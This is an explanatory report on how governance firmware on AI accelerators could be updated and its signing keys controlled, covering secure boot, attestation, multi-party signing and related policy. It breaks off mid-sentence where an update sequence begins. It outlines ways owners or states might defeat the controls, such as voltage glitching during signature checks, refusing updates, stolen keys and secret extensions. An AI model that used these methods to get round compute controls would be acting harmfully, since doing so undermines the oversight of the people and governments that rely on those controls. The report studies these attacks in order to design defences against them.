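# Updating governance firmware on AI chips and revoking its signing keys

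## What governance firmware is and why its rules must change after sale

Governance firmware is low-level code on an AI chip that checks, reports on or enforces compliance with rules about the chip's use. These chips, called accelerators, are built for the large parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. The firmware might make an accelerator report which country it is in, prove how much computation it has done, or stop working without a valid licence. Most of these functions have only been proposed.

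The proposals respond to a weakness in export controls, the main way governments restrict AI chips today. Export controls apply at the point of sale. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, that the controls themselves give a government no way to verify afterwards who is using a chip or where it has gone. He also gives the usual reasons for focusing on hardware: large training runs need facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to chips, and computation can be counted. A rule inside the chip would go wherever the chip went, but it would stay as it was on the day of sale unless somebody changed it, and by then the machine would belong to somebody else.

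### How a chip checks its firmware

Firmware runs underneath any operating system. On an accelerator it starts the chip, sets voltages and clock speeds, and manages memory and the links to neighbouring chips. Several components of an accelerator usually have firmware of their own, as Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of their report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", explain. (Their proposal is a small auditable processor that watches the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules.)

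Suppose a company buys an accelerator for a data centre abroad, and its firmware holds one rule, that the chip may exchange data at full speed with at most 1,000 others. The number is invented, but Ansari's survey includes limits of this kind. The limit is the ruleset, and the governance firmware is the code that applies it by counting and blocking links. The company's engineers would like to train something bigger, so something must stop them from deleting the rule.

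Part of the answer is a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and if the formula is sound, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The engineers' edited copy therefore has a different hash from the firmware with the 1,000-chip rule.

A digital signature ties the hash to whoever issued the file. The chipmaker holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key and the hash to compute a signature, which it attaches to the file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only a holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes. Secure boot runs this check at start-up. A small program in read-only memory computes the hash of the firmware, tests the signature,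 and halts if the test fails. The engineers' copy fails the test because they don't have the private key needed to sign it.

They might then try to replace the public key with one of their own. Manufacturers prevent this by fixing a root key in the hardware. The root key is a public key, or the hash of one, that nobody can rewrite once the chip has left the factory. The chip accepts any other signing key only if a chain of signatures leads back to the root key.

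All this happens inside the data centre, where a regulator cannot see it. Attestation lets an outside verifier check which firmware a chip is running. Each chip holds a unique private key. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with the hash of its running firmware, and the verifier compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. Ansari, drawing on a RAND report, describes the same parts in Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU, which has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, secure boot and signed attestation reports. The basic machinery is therefore already on sale, but its commercial purpose is to protect customers who share a cloud. Ansari sees a substantial gap between that and a system that could withstand a state with physical access to the chip.

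### Evidence and enforcement

Governance firmware could apply the 1,000-chip rule in two ways, and the choice matters a great deal for updating. It could count the links in each job and put the count in a signed report, leaving people to decide what to do about it, or it could refuse link number 1,001.

Say the regulator lowers the limit to 500. Firmware that only produces evidence may need no update, because the limit sits with the verifier, who can hold the same reports to the new number. An update becomes necessary when the counter has a bug or when the verifier wants to know something else. Even then the verifier has a lever: attestation shows which version produced a report, and the verifier can stop accepting reports from old versions. An owner who needs to pass the audit will install the new one without anybody forcing it. ("Owner" here means whoever has physical possession of the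 accelerators and runs them.)

Enforcing firmware stores the limit in the chip. If the limit is lowered from 1,000 chips per job to 500, the chip keeps permitting jobs of 501 to 1,000 chips until its firmware is updated. A voluntary update would therefore work for all owners except the ones the new limit targets, who could keep running these larger jobs by not installing it.

Evidence works only on owners who want something from the verifier. Someone who has smuggled accelerators into a forbidden country will not send reports. The missing reports are informative, but only after the fact, and the chips keep running. Petrie and Aarne draw a similar distinction for physical protection. For verification, they think it is enough that tampering with many devices could not go unnoticed. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker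 can get around the rules, because otherwise the owner could later disable the part that checks the promise and then break it.

The two can also be combined. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that needs occasional authorisation from a manufacturer or regulator to keep running (an operating licence), with each renewal depending on evidence of good behaviour. The chip then enforces consequences that were previously left to auditors, and its firmware also needs compulsory updates.

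Enforcement is by far the less mature of the two. Ansari says hardware off-switches and remote disablement still need research and development. He also cites an estimate for on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations and could support such limits. The estimate is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of work, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

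### Why rules go out of date

Bugs are the least controversial reason to change governance firmware after sale. Ansari cites SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors, which researchers broke repeatedly with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. AI accelerators have had less scrutiny, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) says that, for lack of independent testing, nobody yet knows how secure their protected environments are in practice. Governance firmware is newer still, so it is very likely to ship with flaws.

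Workloads change too. The 1,000-chip rule assumes that training a powerful model takes many chips with fast links between them. According to Ansari, start-ups already train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by the standards of leading laboratories, but the trend weakens the rule. A rule that counts training operations has a similar weakness, because developers can do some of the computation that makes a model capable when the model is used instead of during training.

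Legal thresholds are another reason the rules must change. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. That figure is fixed, but the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Petrie and Aarne, citing the research group Epoch AI, report that a generation of accelerators remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If this trend held, a threshold fixed in a chip when its successor launched would lag behind the growth in training computation by a factor of roughly 40 to 220 by the end of that period. This arithmetic is rough, but no plausible correction would make the lag small.

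The law can also change abruptly. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, and another order revoked it in January 2025. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to chips in third countries and began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Firms in Malaysia had built businesses under the earlier rules. In a statement Martin quotes, Nvidia says it expects Congress and the administration to adapt export limits as technology advances.

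The revoked order shows that some updates loosen rules. An owner would welcome those updates and might press for them while the chipmaker or regulator delayed them.

New risks are the hardest case to plan for because the rule that would address them does not exist when the chip is made. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a processor that can run general-purpose logic rather than a circuit for one fixed test.

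Governments could instead wait for new hardware with new rules. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware with built-in governance functions would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators from frontier work, measured from the day the manufacturer starts work on it. A firmware update could in principle take days. But Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware later proves weak, the chip itself must be replaced.

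### Why the owner makes this different from a phone

Phone makers already send signed updates to hundreds of millions of devices, but their success may not carry over to governance firmware, because a phone's owner usually gains from the update. It closes security holes that thieves could use, and secure boot protects the owner against outsiders. Governance firmware uses the same methods to restrict the owner, who keeps the chip in a locked building and may earn more under the old rules.

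Such an owner can decline the update or unplug the network. Secure boot does not prevent this, because a signature shows who issued the firmware, not whether it is the latest version. After the limit drops from 1,000 chips to 500, the old firmware still has a valid signature. The owner can also attack the hardware. In the most common method, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this can then accept the altered firmware. A company with thousands of identical accelerators can sacrifice a few while learning how to do this.

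Other parties besides the owner have an interest in the update channel, which is everything an update passes through, from the system that builds the code, through the keys that sign it, to the check on the chip. Owners may resist the channel, but they also want bug fixes, and many will accept controls in return for supply. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's monitoring tool if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that the new export rules delay honest buyers.

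The chipmaker writes the code and holds the signing keys. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne think firmware changes would probably need substantial help from chip designers, though not always from the accelerator's main designer, because other firms make some of the components. A chipmaker wants to keep selling abroad, and a reputation for remotely controlling its customers' machines would hurt those sales. Nvidia said in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). An update channel need not be secret, but a customer has reason to worry about any channel that lets someone else change how its chips behave.

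Regulators want to know where chips are and to tighten rules without waiting for a new generation of chips. In the same Taipei Times report, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking. A regulator could act as an approver, whose signature counts towards authorising an update, but it could also face pressure to use that signature for purposes unrelated to AI.

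A foreign state whose companies run the accelerators worries that someone else could disable the chips remotely. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever can switch chips off gains leverage that many states will find unacceptable. China has already voiced suspicions about backdoors in Nvidia's chips. Such a state might demand a say over updates or help its companies avoid them. It might also try to obtain the signing keys and use the update channel against others.

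Outside attackers, such as criminals or intelligence services, also want the keys. One stolen key could let them spy on workloads or shut down machines on any chips that accept it. They could also sell the key to an owner who wants to run firmware without the rules. The central difficulty is that each measure that makes an update harder for the owner to refuse also makes the update channel more useful to whoever captures it.

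### The open question of 2024

In question 74 of their public research agenda, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues ask how to change on-chip governance firmware "while the chip is in operation while remaining resistant to potential attacks". These two requirements conflict because changing code on a working chip requires leaving a way in, which attackers might also use. The discussion that follows the list of questions covers what protected environments on accelerators can do and how secure they are, but not how to update the firmware.

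Two later works go somewhat further. One of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design requirements is a secure update process. Under it, the rules and the logic that checks them can change if, and only if, enough stakeholders named in advance have authorised the change. Different kinds of update could need approval from different stakeholders, and an update could alter the conditions for accepting future updates. A majority could use that last provision to shut out the minority. The requirement states what a solution must do more clearly than the 2024 question does, but it is not a tested mechanism.

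None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey is a method of updating firmware. The closest is joint cryptographic control, which lets a training run start only after every required party has signed. Ansari rates it speculative, reports that no prototype exists, and lists three open problems: how to manage the keys, whom to choose as signatories, and what to do when a signatory does not respond. A scheme for signing updates would face the same problems.

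### What exists in late 2026

The closest commercial service to governance firmware is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs introduced in 2025. A software agent on each server collects data on power, temperature, faults and configuration. This data can serve as evidence, but the service does not enforce any rules. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, with its code open to inspection.

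Fleet Intelligence's integrity check follows the attestation steps above. The agent obtains measurements from the GPU, which signs them with certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root of trust. The agent then sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of GPU, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it can attest only the newer two.

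If new firmware were installed before its hash was added to the published reference values, even a chip that hasn't been tampered with would fail the check. Intel offers a verification service that can examine GPU evidence on a customer's own premises, but it currently relies on Nvidia for the reference values and certificate status. A regulator that wanted its own governance firmware on these chips would need Nvidia to sign the firmware and add its hash to the reference list.

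Customers remain responsible for updates. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, it displays firmware and driver versions and gives a notice when the agent itself is out of date. That is roughly enough for an evidence-only system, which makes old versions visible and leaves somebody else to decide whether they matter.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is not a large number for the industry, since the company says it runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict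 guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will apply. The obvious way to enforce it is to restrict future supply, which works on companies that want more chips.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require location verification for exported chips, oblige chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion, and order a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the committee text's definition of an acceptable mechanism. It covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site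 audits, so the bill does not require firmware. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible on the date of enactment. Chips already abroad could get better techniques developed later only through an update, if at all.

The bill would allow chips to be located but not disabled, as Infobae notes in its report on an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had opposed the requirements in March as untested and possibly unworkable.

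The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Reports conflict on whether the Senate's version already includes the Chip Security Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* stated in November that it did, while Infobae reported that the Senate was still considering whether to include it. The US radio programme Marketplace reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering a requirement for location trackers on some chips. The Act was not law as of that date.

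Foster wants to go further. He told *MIT Technology Review* that next year he will propose licences for operating advanced processors, with each processor verifying its licence before it connects. In 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules that would prevent chips from booting without a proper licence under export controls. Either version would move American policy from gathering evidence to enforcing rules. Because the licence check would run on hardware in the owner's possession, Congress or the regulators would have to decide who may change the check and what happens to a chip whose owner keeps the old one.

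## Choosing who can approve an update

Foster's licence check, like any other rule in firmware, would change only if somebody signed an update. The chipmaker signs updates for the accelerators that data centres use today. Most designs for governance firmware require more signatures, but they differ on how many and whose.

If a regulator wants to lower the limit from 1,000 chips per job to 500, nobody can impose the new limit by any means until the approvers have signed it.

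### Four arrangements

If the chipmaker alone signs updates, it can impose the 500-chip limit without anyone else's approval or block it by refusing to sign. Regulators have to work through the company, and its home government is best placed to do so. If the company loses its key or goes out of business, nobody can repair the firmware. Anyone who steals the key can sign firmware for every chip that accepts it.

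This kind of failure has already happened with ordinary software. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two break-ins from 2008. Intruders reached the server that signed packages for the Linux distribution Fedora, where a passphrase was the key's only protection. At Red Hat, which sells another version of Linux, an attacker got several malicious versions of a remote-login program signed. Red Hat believes the key was safe, because extracting it required physical access to special hardware. Since the attacker didn't need to extract the key, the paper treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having it.

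The chip could instead require signatures from both the chipmaker and a regulator. Neither could then impose a limit without the other's agreement, and a thief would need both keys. But if either signer is unavailable, no update can be approved, not even a bug fix. The chipmaker also has more influence than the regulator, because it writes the code and the regulator can only accept or refuse it. A regulator without engineers who can examine the firmware might sign whatever it received, including an attacker's code. There seems to be no public example of an accelerator on sale that requires both signatures.

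A unanimity rule extends the same idea to more parties. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make it their basic arrangement for an international agreement. The approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into each device during assembly. Any approver could block a rule, which makes it hard for one group to use the firmware for its own political ends. However, protection can only be as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Adding approvers tends to weaken protection further and slow the negotiations. Smaller states could get a say by acting together as one approver.

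A state that can veto new rules by refusing to sign an update can also block security fixes. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw that lets it free a very large number of chips from the rules. It could then refuse to sign the patch and become the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make such agreements unacceptable to key states.

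Unanimity can also fail by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the academic society for cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude, but one trustee lost his. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's statement that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the outcome. Although this key was for decryption, a unanimous signing rule would fail in the same way. According to Turner, a journalist at the technology news site DIGIT, the association switched to requiring two of the three trustees and promised clearer written procedures.

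That is k-of-n approval, under which an update is valid if at least k of n named approvers have signed it. Any k of them can impose a rule, and a thief needs k keys. The system still works with n − k approvers absent, so it takes n − k + 1 to block a rule. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking number at n − k, which is one too few. With five approvers and k = 4, a single refusal leaves four willing signers, and four is enough.)

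Requiring several parties to approve an update remains mostly a proposal. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, suggests renewing compliance firmware through "multisignature contracts". *Governable AI* (2025) proposes the same rule, a minimum number of approvals, for a module that enforces governance rules on AI systems, and compares it to a parliamentary majority. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which would spread thousands of licence-checking blocks through a chip, leaves approval by several parties to future work.

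The main objection is that minorities can be outvoted, as in a parliament. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that throttles a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. The other states might pass it because of a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore have a strong incentive to negotiate enough votes to block new rules alone, which would in effect give each of them a veto. The counterargument is that a supermajority able to overrule one state guards against that state becoming too powerful. States might accept this if none could tell which of them would be overruled.

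Votes need not be equal, and Aarne and Petrie imagine that some multinational companies might bargain for a vote. A wider public could vote as well. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that people affected by a deployed AI agent should decide how much computation it gets. A signed licence would carry their decision to the hardware. The chip would check only the signature, so whoever held the signing key, whether a regulator or a group of representatives, could ignore the vote.

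### How a chip would count signatures

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the same series, gives pseudocode for k-of-n approval. The function takes the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with their signers' names, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and k.

Suppose the table names five approvers, A to E, and k is 3. A file arrives with signatures labelled A, A, B, X and D. The chip first computes the file's hash and starts an empty set of valid signers. It then takes the signatures in order:

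1. A is in the table, and the signature matches the hash under A's public key. The chip adds A to the set.
2. The second A is a duplicate, so the chip skips it.
3. B is in the table, but B signed an earlier draft, so the signature doesn't match this file's hash. The chip does not count it.
4. X is not in the table, so the chip skips it.
5. D's signature passes, which makes two valid signers.

The list ends there, and the function returns false. If E's valid signature had followed, the function would have returned true as soon as the count reached three.

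The function does this simple part of the job correctly. However, like secure boot, it does not check whether the firmware is the latest version, so last year's file with the 1,000-chip limit would still pass. Rejecting the old file requires separate checks, such as those in The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates that grew out of Samuel and colleagues' work. One compares the new version number with the last one accepted, and another rejects update descriptions that have expired. On an accelerator, such checks would need protected memory and a trustworthy clock.

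The table of signers and the value of k come from outside the function. An attacker who could change k from 3 to 1 would need only one stolen key, and one who could rewrite the table would need no stolen keys. Both must be stored where the owner cannot change them, such as in a file that the chip verifies against its root key. The counting code needs the same protection, because an attacker could otherwise replace the function with one that always returns true.

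A smaller flaw is that the function counts names instead of keys. If the table listed one public key under three names, its holder could submit the same signature three times and reach k = 3 alone. The table could contain such duplicates because of a clerical error, or because somebody entered a state three times to give it three votes. The Update Framework avoids this by deriving each key's identifier from a hash of the key and counting each key once. Such a check cannot detect that one organisation controls three different keys.

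The chip also cannot verify that the approvers knew what they were signing. In the signing procedure of *Governable AI*, each signer plugs a hardware key into a terminal, which computes a hash of the rules and sends only that hash to the device to sign. The private key never leaves the device, but the device cannot distinguish the hash of a 500-chip limit from the hash of malicious code. If five approvers all used terminals supplied by the chipmaker, an attacker who controlled those terminals could collect five valid signatures without stealing any keys. Each approver needs to compute the hash on equipment it trusts, after its own engineers have examined the file.

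### Different thresholds for different changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a parameter within a set range. With five approvers, three might be able to set the chip limit anywhere between 400 and 1,000, while new code would need four. This would let routine adjustments go through quickly.

If the range extended down to one chip, three approvers could ban large training runs without changing the code. The chip also has to distinguish parameter changes from code changes. The approvers' signatures should cover the label that identifies the type of update, or an attacker could label a code change as a parameter change and get it accepted with three signatures.

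A third kind of update changes the approval rule itself, by adding a signer, removing one or altering k. Giving these updates the highest threshold works only if approvers can't replace the code that counts signatures under a lower one. For example, if four approvers can replace all the code, they can replace the function that requires five signatures for a new list of signers. Either the approval code must sit in a separate part of the firmware that ordinary updates cannot reach, or every code update must meet the highest threshold. Petrie and Aarne don't work out how to enforce separate thresholds.

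The Update Framework has a well-developed procedure for changing the list of signers. Each new list must have a version number exactly one higher than the last. Enough signers from the old list and enough from the new list must approve the change. The old signers' signatures pass on the authority, and the new signers' signatures show that they hold working keys, which guards against a typing error that would leave nobody able to sign. A machine that has missed several changes must go through them one at a time.

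This does not protect a minority of approvers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three approvers could sign a new list containing only themselves and satisfy both conditions. Requiring all five signatures would stop them, but then the approvers could never replace a lost key, because the change would need that key's signature. Requiring four is a reasonable compromise, though two approvers acting together could then block every change to the list.

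### One combined signature

So far each approver has had its own key, and the chip has counted separate signatures. Cryptographers can also divide one private key into n shares, so that any k shareholders can jointly compute a signature without anyone assembling the whole key. The result is called a threshold signature, and the chip checks it against a single public key like any other. (Samuel and colleagues use the same term for several separate signatures.)

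The main advantage of a threshold signature is that existing secure boot could check it, provided the scheme produces the kind of signature the chip expects. The chip doesn't need to store a table of signers or the number of approvals required (k), so an attacker can't tamper with them there. The approvers could also give new key shares to a different group without changing anything on the chip.

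But the chip cannot tell whether three parties produced the signature or one party with a complete copy of the key. For accelerators already sold, the chipmaker created the signing keys by itself. If it divided one among five governments, they would have to trust that it had deleted the original. New chips could avoid this by using a key that the approvers generated jointly. Even then, k former holders who had kept their old key shares could sign. Different thresholds would need different keys, and a combined signature usually doesn't reveal who took part.

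Petrie and Aarne also want signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Methods for combining several of these signatures into one are less mature than the methods for older schemes. Five separate signatures add little to the size of a firmware file or the time needed to check it, so there is little reason to combine them on new hardware. A combined signature makes more sense as a stopgap for chips that can check only one.

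### Five signers, with numbers

Suppose each signer has a 2% chance per year of having its key stolen and a 10% chance of being unavailable when an update needs a signature. These figures are assumptions, and Samuel and colleagues warn that it is difficult to determine how likely a key is to be compromised. If an update needs k signatures and all these events are independent, the chance of forgery is the chance that thieves steal at least k keys in the same year, and availability is the chance that at least k signers respond.

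For k = 3, the chance that thieves take exactly three keys is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², because there are ten ways to choose three of the five signers. Adding the much smaller chances for four and five keys gives about 0.008%. The same method gives the other rows.

| Rule | Yearly chance of forgery | Chance that enough signers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker alone | 2% | 90% |
| Chipmaker and regulator | 0.04% | 81% |
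| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 59.0% |

On these assumptions, 3-of-5 approval makes both forgery and delays less likely than approval by the chipmaker alone. Requiring each additional approval cuts the chance of forgery by a factor of 100 or more but makes delays more common. If the approvers issued an update every month, k = 3 would produce about one delay in ten years, k = 4 about one a year and k = 5 about five a year.

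Requiring more signatures (a higher k) may delay an update by only a few days, and it guards against forgery whose effects could be permanent. The Update Framework's specification advises operators to assume that an attacker who has stolen a threshold of root keys has already taken over the affected machines, and it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". But urgent security patches also have to wait for the signatures. Keeping keys on machines with no network connection makes theft less likely but probably slows signing.

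The table also leaves out the possibility that an attacker keeps stolen keys and collects more in later years. If nobody noticed the thefts or replaced the keys, the chance that an attacker would hold at least three keys after five years would be about 0.76%, roughly a hundred times the yearly figure. It is therefore worth replacing keys regularly even when no theft has been discovered.

The weakest assumption is that the signers are independent, because five signers may use the same signing device or the same software for generating keys. A flaw in the Linux distribution Debian once made it generate keys that anyone could guess. According to a reply in *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, a mailing-list discussion about updates for vehicles, if enough root keys to meet the signing threshold came from that flawed code, anyone in the world could write new update instructions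 and harm every vehicle.

Suppose a shared flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of exposing all five keys. The chance of forgery is then about 0.108% with k = 3 and 0.100% with k = 5, so the extra signatures lose nearly all their benefit. Samuel and colleagues make the related point that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key. Once k reaches 3, effort is probably better spent on choosing signers with equipment from different suppliers and staff under different governments than on raising k.

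Absences can be linked too. Suppose two of the five signers are allies who are always absent together, still 10% of the time. With k = 3, availability falls from 99.1% to 97.2%, so delays become about three times as common. With k = 5, it rises from 59.0% to 65.6%, because the two absences now fall on the same days. Refusals are harder to include in this calculation, because a government that dislikes a rule will withhold its signature every time the others propose it, and the 10% absence rate doesn't account for that.

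### When the approvers cannot agree

An approver's refusal to sign an update is more dangerous when firmware expires. In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie propose giving each update a limited lifetime, such as three months. A chip that has not received a new update by then locks down, so owners could not keep the old rules by never updating. But if all approvers must sign each new version and they fail to agree before the current one expires, every chip under the agreement locks down.

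An approver could use that deadline to extract large concessions. In the worst case Aarne and Petrie consider, an approver that has found a way around the controls on its own chips refuses to sign anything, and everyone else's chips shut down while its own keep working.

The proposal sets different signature requirements for changing the rules and for keeping them. A new ruleset needs every approver's signature, but extending the current one takes only one signature in the simplest version and a majority in a stricter version. If the approvers cannot agree on the 500-chip limit, the 1,000-chip limit stays in force for another three months, so the failed talks do not shut down an industry.

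But this makes a new kind of cheating possible. Suppose one signature can extend a version. All five approvers publicly sign the 500-chip limit, and then one of them secretly signs an extension of the 1,000-chip firmware for some of its own data centres. The chips there receive a valid extension and cannot detect that a newer version exists, so the cheating state keeps the 1,000-chip limit in those data centres while its rivals follow the new one.

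Aarne and Petrie list three remedies, which can be combined. One is to require more signatures for an extension. This makes secret extension harder, but it brings back the original problem, because fewer approvers can then block an extension by refusing. If an extension needs e signatures out of n, then e approvers can collude to grant one secretly, and n − e + 1 can shut the chips down by refusing. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With five approvers and e = 3, either abuse takes three of them. With three approvers and e = 2, either takes only two, and Aarne and Petrie point out that those two could then make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome such leverage as a way to secure a fair distribution of benefits or a higher standard of safety.

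Another remedy is to combine attestation with protection that stops the owner from returning to older firmware afterwards. This works for chips that outsiders know about and can query, but a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit while running them in a secret data centre. Elsewhere in their report, Aarne and Petrie suggest denying operating licences to missing chips, which helps only if the cheating state cannot sign those licences itself.

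The last of the three remedies builds the restriction into the approvers' own signing equipment. Each approver's private key would be kept inside a tamper-resistant processor like those on the accelerators. The processor would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed, keep a record of its past signatures, and refuse to sign an extension that conflicted with an update it had already approved. The proposal leaves the details to further research.

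Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, one might argue that its development should continue only while all the major parties consent. They think this would be easier if research chips were separate from deployment chips, which run finished models, so that a dispute about training did not stop a hospital's AI system. The deployment chips could fall back on a baseline ruleset, which would permit a minimum of computation that no later update could take away. If that minimum covered most uses other than research, they think a separate extension procedure might be unnecessary, but they say a baseline ruleset would be very hard to build into early versions.

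### Proving that a signature was never given

The signatures on an update prove that it was approved, so a secret extension would contain proof of the cheating. All approvers must sign a new ruleset, and anyone who also extends the old one has therefore signed two conflicting files. Separate signatures would identify the signer on both files, but a combined signature might not show who took part in the extension. In either case, the proof stays inside the secret data centre unless somebody brings it out.

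An honest approver has difficulty proving that it did not sign an update, because signing leaves no mark on the key or on the public version of the firmware. Petrie and Aarne think that proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. Each device would have to report everything it had signed, in a form that its holder could not edit. A chip could also refuse any approval missing from a public log, but it would need to know what the log contains.

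It is hard to ensure that the approved device records every signature made with a state's key. If the state generated the key on an ordinary computer and then loaded it into the device, a copy might survive, and the device would have no record of what the copy signed. Generating the key inside the device and making it impossible to export would prevent this, but would leave the state with no backup if the device failed. Under a unanimity rule, the approvers could not then agree on any new rules. A state that wants to avoid the cryptographers' mistake will keep backups and let inspectors examine each one. Where one signature is enough for an extension, a state could cheat by signing with a single undeclared backup.

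## Checking and installing an update on a working cluster

After enough approvers have signed the 500-chip limit, each accelerator still has to check the file containing the new rule, store it, restart with it, and recover if it is faulty. Phones and servers do all this routinely, and the same steps should work on an accelerator. But some of these steps exist to protect owners from faulty updates, and an owner who doesn't want the new limit can use them to keep the old rules.

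### The signed description of an update

Firmware arrives with a manifest, a signed description that the chip reads before it installs anything. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, is developing a manifest format called SUIT (Software Update for Internet of Things). *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021) argues for a standard format that protects an update whatever route it takes, so the chip doesn't have to trust the server, cable or USB stick that delivered the file.

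The *Platform Security Boot Guide* (2020) from Arm, which designs processors that other companies build into their chips, lists what a manifest must contain. The hash and size identify the exact firmware file. The product class identifies the hardware the firmware is meant for. Without it, an attacker who cannot forge firmware might still disable a chip by sending it genuine firmware for another model. The image type shows which component the firmware is for, and a version number lets the chip reject older firmware.

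Arm allows manufacturers to keep the security version separate from the ordinary version number. Suppose the firmware with the 1,000-chip limit has security version 7. A release that corrects a spelling mistake in a log message can keep that number, and owners can switch freely between the two releases. The release with the 500-chip limit needs security version 8, because otherwise chips would still accept the firmware with the old limit.

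Dependencies on other firmware are optional in Arm's list, but large systems need them. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* for its H100 and H200 servers says that servers running either of two early releases must get an intermediate release before version 24.09.1, and that anyone who skips it has to do a factory reset. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* for the newer B200 servers also has owners install a transition package before the latest one. The chip could enforce this order if the manifest specified it.

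Arm's list has no expiry date like the one in The Update Framework. An expiry date stops a chip from installing firmware after that date, whereas an update lifetime limits how long the chip may run it.

The approvers should sign the manifest as well as the firmware. If they signed only the firmware, an owner could pair the genuine 1,000-chip firmware with a fake manifest that gave it security version 8. Arm recommends a format that allows several signatures, citing the example of critical infrastructure that accepts an update only if both the firmware's author and the operator have signed it. Governance firmware needs a second signer other than the operator, because the operator could block every new rule by refusing to sign.

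Arm recommends SUIT for small devices such as microcontrollers. For larger processors, it recommends X.509 certificates, the format that websites use to prove their identity. An accelerator's firmware runs on small control processors inside a very large chip, so either could work.

### From signed file to running code

Arm (2024) specifies an update procedure for its A-profile processors, the kind found in phones and servers. Nothing obliges an accelerator to follow it, but it is unusually exact about interruptions. In the two-slot version, the chip runs firmware from one slot and writes new firmware to the other. The early checks below follow Arm's *Secure Firmware Update*, a worked example from its automotive software. For the 500-chip limit, the sequence would be:

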